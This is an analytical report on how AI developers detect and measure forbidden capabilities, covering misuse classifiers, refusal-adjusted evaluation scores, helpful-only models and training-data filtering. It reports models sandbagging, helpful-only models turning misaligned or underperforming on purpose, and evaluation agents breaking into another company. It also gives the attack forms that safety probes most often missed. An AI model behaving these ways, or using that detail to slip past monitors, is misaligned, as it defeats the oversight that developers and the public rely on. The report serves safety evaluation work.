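# Testing AI for capabilities and uses its developer forbids

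## What a bar removes, and what detection needs

Companies that develop large AI models put some subjects and uses off limits. They train models to refuse requests for help with weapons, leave certain documents out of the training data, and prohibit customers from using the product for fraud or surveillance. Often the limit is the company's own policy, but sometimes it comes from outside. For example, criminal law restricts what anyone may do with sexual images of children, and governments keep the design of nuclear weapons secret. In this report, a bar is any rule that keeps a capability or a use out of a model's training, its tests or the product.

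A developer that bars a capability or use still has to enforce the bar, which requires some knowledge of what is forbidden. Someone must notice when a user is attempting it, know how much the model could have helped, and decide what to do about the user. A strict enough bar may remove this knowledge along with the capability.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, bans weapons work in its *Usage Policy*, including designing or acquiring nuclear weapons and producing fissile material for them. The policy applies to anyone who sends the models a request. Suppose a user asks Claude how enrichment plants work, what inspectors look for in them and which components governments control for export, and an automated filter flags the conversation. A graduate student in arms control might ask all of those questions, and so might a buyer for a clandestine programme. The flag doesn't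 show which of them is asking, and Anthropic notes in the policy that running into a block is not by itself a sign of a violation. A person has to read the exchange and decide. In July 2026 Anthropic was recruiting for that job with an advert, *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026), that describes the work as reading real exchanges and quickly judging whether they are benign research or a credible attempt at harm.

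The filter in this example is a safeguard, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* defines as a protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The definition also covers training a model to refuse and identity checks on accounts. This filter is a classifier, which Anthropic describes as "an AI system that automatically categorizes content". It scores requests, answers or both, and the developer chooses the score above which a conversation is flagged.

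A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, whether or not the released version would do it. Anthropic separates this from testing obedience when it prepares a release. It checks whether Claude adheres to the policy on topics such as self-harm, and runs separate risk assessments for high-risk domains such as cyber harm. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents passes the adherence check, but the check doesn't show how much it could reveal about them, so developers also test helpful-only models, which are trained to answer every request. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sets a more demanding standard. The tester should name a harmful outcome and a particular actor, work out what that actor already has, and ask which obstacle the model removes and which remain. On this view, a clear explanation of uranium enrichment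 adds little for someone with no centrifuges but may add a good deal for a state with a civilian nuclear industry.

In red-teaming, testers try to make a system produce harmful results so that the developer can fix the weaknesses they find. This measures how well the system's safeguards hold up, whereas a capability evaluation of the kind just described measures how dangerous the model would be without them.

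### Where a bar acts, and what it can damage

A bar can apply to training data, evaluation, red-teaming or permitted use, with quite different consequences. Anthropic's weapons ban applies to permitted use, so it binds customers but leaves the company's own staff free to test Claude on the same subjects. The policy also prohibits customers from jailbreaking (writing prompts designed to get past the safeguards) "without prior authorization from Anthropic", so the company can still authorize testers of its choosing. It also invites users to apply for adjusted safeguards for some security and life-science work.

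If a bar on red-teaming stops testers from trying to produce the forbidden material, or from keeping what they produce, nobody learns where the safeguard fails. Under a bar on evaluation, the developer cannot measure the capability directly and must infer it from related evidence. Data filtering removes documents on a subject before training. If it succeeds, there is less capability to measure, but a model trained without those documents may also be poor at recognizing suspicious conversations about the subject.

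Three kinds of knowledge are at risk: the ability to recognise the forbidden use when it occurs, a measure of how well the model could perform it, and the judgement of staff who can interpret a particular case and act on it. One job can require all three. Another Anthropic advert, *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives*, describes a post whose holder designs capability evaluations, works with engineers on detection systems and responds when a dangerous query needs a quick decision.

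One can also happen without the other, as a case at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, shows. In June 2025 the company's automated system detected an account in which a user had described scenes of gun violence. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that human reviewers examined the account and the company banned it, but did not tell the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". The Decoder, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that about a dozen employees had discussed alerting the police and that management decided against it. Eight months later, the user killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to police accounts in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

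OpenAI's detection had worked on that account, though the company found a second one belonging to the same person only after the name became public. The dispute is over what OpenAI decided to do about the first account. OpenAI has since brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts and relaxed its criteria, so it can now refer a case even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under the new criteria. The matter is now in the courts, and OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) also records an apology to the town from chief executive Sam Altman. No bar seems to have kept the reviewers from the material they needed, so the case is poor evidence that abstaining leaves a developer unable to detect forbidden uses. It is also a reason not to blame a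 bar for every bad decision about such uses. OpenAI later sought expertise on people who become violent, which no test of the model would have supplied.

### The argument that abstaining causes blindness

Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Enforcing a ban takes recognition, measurement and judgement.
2. People and classifiers acquire these from instances: realistic requests, a model's best answers to them, and cases that somebody has already decided.
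3. A bar on a capability or use takes the instances away, or forbids staff to make them.
4. So the more completely a developer observes a bar, the less able it becomes to enforce it.

Hiring at the large developers lends some support to the idea that competence comes from knowing the subject well. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic for roles meant to prevent misuse, in fields from explosives to financial scams. Anthropic told Axios that its safety analysts must be able to think like someone trying to evade detection, and the jobs call for real-world expertise as well as coding. At the same time, OpenAI was advertising for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, at up to $445,000 a year. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) had noted similar recruitment at both companies in March.

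The way classifiers are built supports this more directly. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built detectors for requests to carry out cyberattacks. Security experts selected and labelled the short attack requests, along with harmless questions that look like attacks, such as requests to explain how a famous breach happened. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic trained its weapons classifiers on synthetic conversations, which a model generates from written rules about what is forbidden and what is allowed. Both companies had to produce or collect examples of forbidden requests before a classifier could learn to spot them.

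Recognising something takes less skill than doing it; a bank clerk can spot a forged note without being able to make one. Anthropic's job advert for a nuclear analyst supports this. The company requires a degree in physics or a nuclear-related field, or comparable experience, and a background in content moderation or policy enforcement. It does not list experience of designing weapons. The preferred qualifications include an understanding of where the real risk lies, such as how someone might acquire the material, and familiarity with international inspections. People gain this knowledge in non-proliferation work, which aims to stop weapons programmes. The advert shows what Anthropic expects a reviewer to need, but gives little indication of how well reviewers perform.

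If the reply is right, the second premise is too strong. Recognition needs instances of people asking, both innocent and malicious, and a developer can have plenty of those without ever holding a working design. The reply seems convincing for recognition and for much of judgement, but less so for measurement. To measure how much a model could contribute to a weapon, somebody has to ask it the questions and somebody has to know whether the answers are right, and the clerk's skill with banknotes doesn't help with either task.

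### Why most flags are false alarms

How much recognition the staff need, as opposed to the software, depends on how rare the misuse is. Let p be the share of conversations that are misuse, s the share of misuse that the classifier detects, and f the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. Then sp of all conversations are real cases with a flag, f(1 − p) are harmless ones with a flag, and the share of flags that are real is

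sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

In an invented example, a classifier detects 95% of misuses and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. If 10 in a million conversations are misuses, it catches 9 or 10 of them but also flags about 1,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations are misuses.

Computer security encountered this problem long ago. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that an intrusion detection system is useful only if its false alarm rate is very low. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) repeats the point and adds that there is still no clear understanding of how low is low enough. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), on finding malicious commands among ordinary ones, reports far more false alarms than its researchers had expected, enough to overwhelm analysts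 and hide the true cases. Tightening the classifier to reduce false alarms risks missing more attacks.

Published error rates for current systems allow a rough comparison. Kramár and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that needs little compute and takes as input the large model's internal activity while it processes a request. Their selected version raised a false alarm on 0.7% of short, ordinary coding requests and missed 8.6% of short attacks. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flags 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier Anthropic system. The table applies these rates to the same assumed 10 misuses in a million. The true frequency is surely different for cyberattacks and for weapons, so the rows can't be used to rank the systems.

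| Classifier | Flags per million conversations | Real cases among them | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented figures above | about 1,010 | 9 or 10 | 0.9% |
| Selected probe, Kramár and colleagues | about 7,010 | about 9 | 0.13% |
| Earlier Anthropic system | 3,800 | 10 at most | 0.26% at most |
| Newer system, Cunningham and colleagues | 500 | 10 at most | 2% at most |

Even in the best row, 49 flags in 50 are false. Both teams add a second classifier that uses more compute and looks only at what the first one finds doubtful, which helps. But somebody still has to sort what remains, and the outcome depends heavily on that person's skill. If a reviewer in the invented example confirms 90% of the real cases but also wrongly confirms one harmless conversation in ten, the company acts against about 100 innocent users and 8 or 9 guilty ones. If the reviewer wrongly confirms only one harmless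 conversation in a hundred, the number of innocent users falls to about 10.

The false alarms are also unlikely to be easy to recognize. The Google DeepMind probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, nearly ten times its rate on ordinary coding requests. The flagged cases will therefore include a disproportionate number of students and professionals in the field the bar covers, and a reviewer needs to know that field to tell them from the rare attacker.

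### What a test without misses can prove

That calculation assumed a detection rate of 95%. A real developer has to measure the rate by testing, and a bar can impair that testing in ways that even a skilled reviewer cannot make up for.

Suppose a developer tests its classifier on n independent examples of the forbidden request and the classifier catches every one. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of this result is (1 − m)ⁿ. The developer can rule out, at 95% confidence, any miss rate that would make that result less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on m of roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 30 examples without a miss, the miss rate could still be about 10%. With 3,000 examples, the limit falls to about 0.1%. With no examples, the developer can't rule out any miss rate.

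False alarms are much easier to measure than misses, because harmless conversations are plentiful and a developer can run the classifier over a million of them. This is how Anthropic can report a flag rate as small as 0.05%. Measuring misses requires forbidden examples, and a developer can't tell from the number of flags whether misses are common. In the first calculation, a fall in the detection rate from 95% to 50% would reduce the flags from about 1,010 to 1,005, a drop too small to notice.

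The formula also assumes that the test examples resemble the misuse that will occur. In the Google DeepMind results, the share of attacks a probe missed depended heavily on their form. The selected probe missed 8.6% of short attack requests, 26% of attacks whose malicious purpose emerged over several turns, and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. A simpler probe missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the attacks placed inside very long documents. A developer with only short examples would have thought the simpler probe mediocre and not learned that it was close to useless for long documents. Testing on 3,000 near-copies of one request would be no better, because they are not independent and count for far fewer than 3,000 examples.

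A bar on making examples therefore limits what anyone can know about the safeguard, however good it is. The developer can look for lawful stand-ins and run a proxy test on them. The 3/n limit then holds for the stand-ins, but whether it also holds for the forbidden thing depends on how similar the two are. Checking this requires at least a few examples of the forbidden thing, or someone with permission to see them.

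## Models trained to refuse, and the versions built to test them

Refusal training limits the developer less than most other restrictions do. The developer trains the model to decline requests on a forbidden subject, but the documents on that subject stay in the training data, and the model keeps much of what it learned from them. Refusals make this knowledge hard to measure. A capability evaluation usually gives the model a task and scores the answer, and a refusal gets no credit, so the total score alone doesn't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it.

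Let c be the share of tasks the model would complete if it tried, and r the share it refuses. If refusals count as failures and fall evenly over the tasks, hard and easy alike, the measured score is

c(1 − r).

A model that could complete 60% of the tasks but refuses 70% of them scores 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. If the next version could complete 75% of the tasks but refuses 80%, it scores 15%, and the developer sees a decline in a capability that has grown. A tester who has counted the refusals can correct for them by dividing the score by (1 − r), where r is the refusal rate, which brings 18% back to 60%.

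That correction works only if refusals fall evenly across tasks, but developers train models to refuse the dangerous ones. Suppose a test has 30 routine tasks and 70 dangerous ones, and a model completes 60% of the routine tasks and refuses all the dangerous ones. It scores 18% again, and dividing by 0.3 gives 60% again, but the 60% now describes only the routine tasks. The model's true rate over the whole test would be 25% if it could have completed 10% of the dangerous tasks, and 81% if it could have completed 90% of them. The tester can tell only that the true rate lies between the measured score and that score plus the percentage of tasks refused, here between 18% and 88%.

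### Correcting a score for refusals

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on safety tests published with the model in September, gives both ends of this range for four biology tests. The first score counts refusals as failures. The second, which OpenAI calls refusal-adjusted, counts both refusals and "safe completions" (general answers that leave the question partly unanswered) as successes. The middle column below applies the division by (1 − r) to OpenAI's two figures.

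| Test | Refusals as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals as successes | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI's correction for refusals changes whether Astra passes only on the test of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn in the lab and rarely write down. Astra's scores on the 60 questions correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals or evasions and 6 errors. Its uncorrected score is well below the expert baseline of 80%, but its corrected score passes it, so Astra passes three of the four thresholds instead of two. OpenAI treats the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, its label for a model that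 could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat.

The refusal-adjusted score is flawed because it rises when a model becomes more cautious. Astra refused more than its predecessors on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some reported scores mostly to its safety training rather than new ability. As an upper bound, the score is good enough for a decision to take precautions, but it is a poor way to track a capability from one model to the next.

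Two scores may also not be comparable even when both are said to account for refusals. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra for OpenAI and left refused questions out of the count, as in the middle column. OpenAI counted refusals as successes in its own results, which appear in the same system card as SecureBio's.

All of this assumes that the tester can spot a refusal. OpenAI uses probes for that, but a model can also give a thin or deliberately wrong answer, which researchers call sandbagging. *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of a check for this. The company drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its dangerous-capability tests and had another Claude model grade each one for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. Such a check depends on how well the grader knows the subject, because a plausible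 but deliberately wrong answer looks much like an honest mistake.

### A version that answers

Developers can avoid most of these corrections by testing a helpful-only model, which has been trained to follow instructions and work through problems but not to refuse harmful requests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a helpful-only version of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained this way. A model fresh from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, hasn't learned to refuse either, but it also hasn't learned to work as an assistant. It may continue a question instead of answering it, and a test would then understate its ability.

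Nor can a developer always go back to a saved copy from the day before safety training began. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that companies may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time. There is then no earlier copy to test, and the developer has to build a helpful-only version for the purpose. (A model whose training data never covered the subject is a different problem, since testers would have to teach it the subject first.)

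Developers also give some outsiders access to these versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model it released in September 2026 describes panels of experts and non-experts, some from outside the company, who tried to plan biological or chemical attacks with the model's help. Most participants used an earlier helpful-only checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. OpenAI gave SecureBio helpful-only checkpoints and two safeguarded configurations of Astra, and switched off its classifiers for the capability tests.

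Anthropic sells customers the September model in two configurations with identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Claude Fable 5.1 is for the public, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is for vetted organisations and has looser safeguards in biology and security. Anthropic in one place describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards and reflecting the model's underlying capabilities, but also reports that it refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. A low score from Mythos 5.1 on a dangerous task could therefore still be due to refusal rather than inability.

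Experts can still disagree about how much a model helps after its refusals are removed. Anthropic's reviewers rated the model's help on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Two chemists judged it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. The biologists' median rating was 2. Science fellows at the company also took part and found that they needed their own expertise to phrase questions that got useful answers. A developer that tests a helpful-only model without staff who know the field would probably underestimate what the model can do, much as it would if the model refused.

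### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI argued in March 2025 that companies should test and report both versions, which they call pre-mitigation and post-mitigation models. Tests without safeguards approximate the worst an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards or stealing the weights. Tests with safeguards give only a lower bound on what an ordinary user can get, because people keep finding new jailbreaks.

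Bowen and colleagues mainly argue that a developer needs both tests, because either result alone is compatible with opposite decisions. If a model refuses every dangerous request and has no dangerous capabilities, the developer could publish the weights for anyone to download. If it refuses but does have dangerous capabilities, they would at most allow access through the developer's own servers, with serious protection against theft of the weights. A model that often complies may still be safe to release if it lacks dangerous capabilities, but the developer has learned that its safeguards won't be enough for a more capable successor. Only a model that has dangerous capabilities and often complies clearly has to wait for better safeguards.

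According to the paper's survey, which covers the period up to early 2025, hardly any developers had published results for both versions. OpenAI was an exception, with detailed comparisons for its o1 model. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3 and 3.5 for weapons risks, but did not say how often that version refused or report results for the released one. Google reported dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards in place, and said, without giving a rate, that the model refused more often than its predecessors. Meta published a single sentence on weapons for Llama 3.1, which did not make clear which version it had tested. DeepSeek and Alibaba reported no such tests. Outside evaluators did little to fill the gap, because METR, which measures how well models work on their own, and Britain's AI Safety Institute had mostly tested released models.

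Bowen and colleagues wanted governments to require disclosure to approved public bodies. A draft of the European Union's code of practice already called for the comparison. They accepted that security concerns might prevent full publication, but said a company should then at least state whether its model crossed a threshold.

The 2026 system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic come closer to this, though neither company reports both versions throughout. For its four "High" biology tests, OpenAI gives the two scores in the table above, both from a model that refuses. For the more demanding "Critical" level, which concerns help to experts with novel threats, it also publishes results from a new helpful-only version:

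| Harmless stand-in task | Astra | Helpful-only version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of small changes to a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Ranking of virus–host interactions | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tasks and slightly worse on the first, and neither version reached a threshold. That is roughly what one would expect if the released model had little reason to refuse such tasks. The comparison suggests that refusals hid little ability on these stand-in tasks, but it shows little about how much ability they would hide on the dangerous work the tasks represent.

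Anthropic acknowledges that its red-teaming, trials with human participants and automated tests for known biological weapons were all prone to "refusal-based underperformance". It therefore took several of the scores from the earlier helpful-only snapshot, but it doesn't make clear which ones. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, against a benchmark of 0.80, and Anthropic doesn't identify which version it tested when it discusses those results. An earlier summary in the card contradicts this account by describing all the evaluations as run on the final snapshot. Anthropic already treats the model as able to help with known weapons, so the ambiguity doesn't affect any decision, but outsiders can't use the scores to work out what the safeguards contribute.

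Anthropic did report results for both versions in a different field. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 covers a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign. The fully trained model refused, which alone would not have shown whether it was able to run one. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version was well below the ability to run a campaign on its own.

### How much refusal hides as models grow

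FAR.AI also measured the difference directly, on models whose weights anyone can download. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared the released version of each model with versions whose safeguards they had removed. They tested Meta's Llama-3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family.

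Ideally, the researchers would have asked realistic dangerous questions and had experts mark the answers, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be a security risk. They therefore tested knowledge and willingness separately. For knowledge, they used a public multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless but cover material close to weapons work. They recorded whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability, instead of having it write an answer, so even a model inclined to refuse produced a usable answer. For willingness, they had a language model generate open-ended dangerous requests and used a safety classifier to discard the harmless ones, which left 283 on biological weapons. Another model then judged whether each response complied.

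They then multiplied accuracy by the compliance rate to get what they call effective dangerous capability. This is the c(1 − r) of the earlier calculation, since compliance is the share of requests the model does not refuse. Although the product was a distorted measure of ability in that calculation, it is what they want to measure here, because an attacker gains nothing from knowledge the model doesn't provide. The safety gap is the difference in effective dangerous capability between the version without safeguards and the released version.

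On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, although one with 70 billion parameters complied much more often than the rest. The altered models complied with up to 95%. If compliance rose from 5% to 95%, the product of accuracy and compliance would rise from about 0.04 to about 0.81 for the largest model, and from about 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest.

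The most important result for a developer is that, as the models got larger, effective dangerous capability stayed roughly flat with safeguards in place but rose without them. A company that tested only its released models would have seen little change across the model family and missed a 30-percentage-point increase in underlying knowledge.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones they used to measure knowledge, in which case the product would overstate the danger. One way of removing the safeguards also made responses to ordinary trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, although the multiple-choice scores did not reflect this. Another way left quality almost unchanged. The two model families also had fairly simple safeguards. In a shorter account, *A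 Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only* (2025), the team adds that its question sets are deliberately small and may not bring out everything a model can do.

### What else changes when a model stops refusing

A tester wants a helpful-only model to match the released model in everything except its refusals, but it may differ in other ways, including lower quality.

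One possible difference between helpful-only and safety-trained models is misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer or user wants. Training on something narrow, such as wrong answers in one field, can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The lack of safety training did not cause such broad misalignment by itself in OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* gives that model a misalignment score of 7%, with the bad answers coming from a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Further training on incorrect answers made both the helpful-only model and the safety-trained one broadly misaligned, to a similar degree. When OpenAI trained o3-mini with a method that rewarded wrong answers or insecure code, it found the effect strongest in a helpful-only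 version, so in that setting the lack of safety training seems to have made the model more susceptible.

A 2026 comparison of five existing helpful-only models, three of them versions of Claude and two built on Alibaba's Qwen, gave less reassuring results. One of the Qwen models was often badly misaligned, suggesting crimes to users and expressing a wish for world domination. The helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 was misaligned much more rarely, and when it was, it mostly expressed a wish for fewer restrictions. The problem with the helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 was that it still refused many harmful requests. Most of the five models also went along with users' delusions.

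The researchers then trained helpful-only models of their own. Simply training models to comply reproduced many of these faults. An equal amount of training on harmless material did not make the models seriously misaligned, so the compliance training itself is a likely cause. When the researchers added training on a written description of the character the model should have, misalignment fell considerably, but the flattery persisted and one variant became more likely to underperform on purpose.

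The remaining refusals are probably the worst of these side effects for capability testing, because they bring back the error that the helpful-only version is supposed to remove. Anthropic's helpful-only model occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though the company believes this does not significantly affect its conclusions. One of those conclusions is that Mythos 5.1 cannot yet replace the rare specialists whom a novel weapon would require. Anthropic bases this partly on experts' work with the helpful-only snapshot, so leftover refusals would make the finding too reassuring.

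A model's tendency to please can also mislead testers. Anthropic's red-teamers found that the model gave overoptimistic plans and guessed at figures for yield and dose, which it readily revised when challenged. The company saw some of this in the ordinary model too, but thinks it may be more pronounced in the helpful-only one. Testers could therefore misjudge what the released model can do. A non-expert might overestimate the danger, while an expert who noticed the errors might rate the model lower than a better-behaved version would deserve.

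### Does the test create the forbidden thing?

A developer that forbids help with weapons can seem to break its own rule when it trains a model to give that help. Training this helpful-only version also creates a security risk, because anyone who steals its weights does not have to defeat the safeguards built into the released model. Bowen and colleagues warn that break-ins and disloyal insiders are a particular risk for organisations that keep unprotected weights for research.

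The FAR.AI results weaken the objection. Accuracy hardly changed when the safeguards were removed, so the released models already contained the knowledge, and the altered versions were just more likely to share it. The objection has almost no force for models with downloadable weights, because outsiders can make such a version even if the developer doesn't. A developer that declines to make one mainly risks knowing less than other people about what its model can do.

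When a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer usually limits who can use the helpful-only version and guards its files. OpenAI now encrypts Astra checkpoints and controls access to them more strictly. It also monitors all internal use of Astra with tools, and the monitoring system alerts staff who can stop the work. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after agents in one of its evaluations broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The incident also shows that restricting who can open a model's files doesn't restrain a model that has tools and is already running.

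The people authorised to use the helpful-only version include outside experts, evaluation companies and, in Anthropic's trials, non-experts invited because they lack training. All of them can see answers that the public version would withhold. A developer can reduce this exposure by using the helpful-only version only for tests on which the released model often refuses, and relying on upper and lower bounds on the released model's score for other tests. On the published-protocol test in the first table, the way OpenAI counted refusals changed the score by four points, and Astra stayed below the threshold either way. On the tacit-knowledge test, it changed the score by 27 points and determined whether Astra reached the threshold.

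Restricted access also answers the objection only where the developer made the rule and can make exceptions to it. Anthropic and OpenAI can exempt their testers from their own usage policies. But where the law forbids anyone to make the material, storing it securely and limiting access to approved users is no defence.

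## Dangerous biology left out of the training data

A helpful-only model is useful to testers because it still has the knowledge that refusals would otherwise withhold. Developers filter training data to try to keep that knowledge out of the model, so that someone who gets past its refusals gains little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities, but also lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality.

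The developer first chooses which subject to remove, such as virology relevant to weapons, and which neighbouring subjects to keep, such as ordinary biology. Software then scores every document by how closely it deals with the unwanted subject. It can also score single tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. The developer sets a threshold and removes or masks whatever scores above it. The developer then usually trains two models, one on the filtered text and one on all the text. Testers ask both models questions about the removed subject, its neighbours and unrelated subjects. Without the unfiltered model, they couldn't tell whether a low score was due to the filter or to the model being too small to have learned the subject anyway.

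### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and Britain's AI Security Institute followed these steps with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To build the filter, they had a language model list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on subjects close to biological weapons. A simple text search then flagged as suspect any training document containing two or more of these terms. About 92% of the training documents passed this check.

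The stricter of their two filters removed every suspect document, which made up 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of a smaller, higher-quality collection used at the end of training. The weaker filter also removed every suspect document from the main data, but sent those in the final collection to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. The researchers had trained that classifier on about 198,000 documents, including papers that experts had labelled. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

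O'Brien and colleagues, like the FAR.AI team, measured what the models had learned with a public multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge closely related to weapons work. Always choosing the longest answer on this test scores 46%, although guessing among four options should score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version that presents each option separately and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability. On this version the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version they did worse than the unfiltered model but kept some ability. A method called circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful text, suppressed more of that ability. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology in the filtered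 models.

Filtering had a clearer advantage when the researchers tried to teach the models the missing subject. Earlier safeguards for models with downloadable weights had typically failed within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject. The researchers also trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, as a business might when adapting a model for its own use. This training soon undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models performed no better on the removed subject than before.

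Supplying the missing text in the prompt was far more effective. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models to answer them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because filtering had removed their knowledge of the facts but not their ability to read. Adding circuit breaking also impaired their ability to answer from the abstract, but no defense the researchers tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

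O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can search for the text can also read it, so the model may add little. That is fair for their own questions, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. It is less convincing for a novice who needs a difficult paper explained or several papers combined, which the test did not cover. If a developer tests a filtered model without documents or a search tool, the score doesn't show what the model will do in a product that has them.

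Besides removing papers, the researchers tried teaching the models false biology. They had another model rewrite the removed papers with errors, subtle in one set and obvious in the other, and added the results to the last stage of training. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the scores it was meant to lower. The researchers suspect that text about biology, even when wrong, helped the models guess at multiple-choice questions.

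### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents can discard harmless text, such as a page on farming with one paragraph about disease. It may also miss a dangerous sentence in a page about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore scored individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities (theirs ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters), so they used medicine as a stand-in for the dangerous subject and biology as a related subject to keep.

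Labelling every token by hand would have been impractical, so Rathi and Radford used an existing language model and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can often interpret. They found 600 features that respond to medical content. If a token strongly activated at least two of them, they labelled it medical, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with some medical activity so that it covered phrases and not just keywords. They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier, which needed little enough computation to run over the whole training collection.

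They then tried two ways of filtering. In masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it, but this leaves gaps in the sentences.

The main measure was loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Filtering tokens raised loss on medical text as much as filtering documents did, but raised loss on biology text less. The difference between the two methods grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The document-filtered model matched an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth.

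The 7,000-fold figure makes the effect look larger than it is, because small improvements in loss can take enormous amounts of computing. But the filtered models' answers also got much worse. The models scored close to chance on two medical examinations, and their free answers to common health questions were correct 10 or 20 times less often (the paper gives both figures). One answer was that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. The models did no worse in general science and the humanities, and slightly worse in biology.

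When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's token labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing a token, which filters out nearly all of the subject but also more text on other subjects, and rely on a large model to learn those other subjects from what remains.

### How long the ignorance lasts

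The reason usually given for filtering the training data of models with downloadable weights is that it makes them resist retraining, and estimates of that resistance vary widely. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, compared several methods on the same task, again with medicine as the stand-in. They counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker must train a model on before it predicts such papers as well as the same model built without filtering. Besides filtering, they tested a method that follows every 50 ordinary training steps with one that makes the model worse at predicting the removed documents.

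| Method | Tokens to recover, 113 million parameters | Tokens to recover, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after training | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

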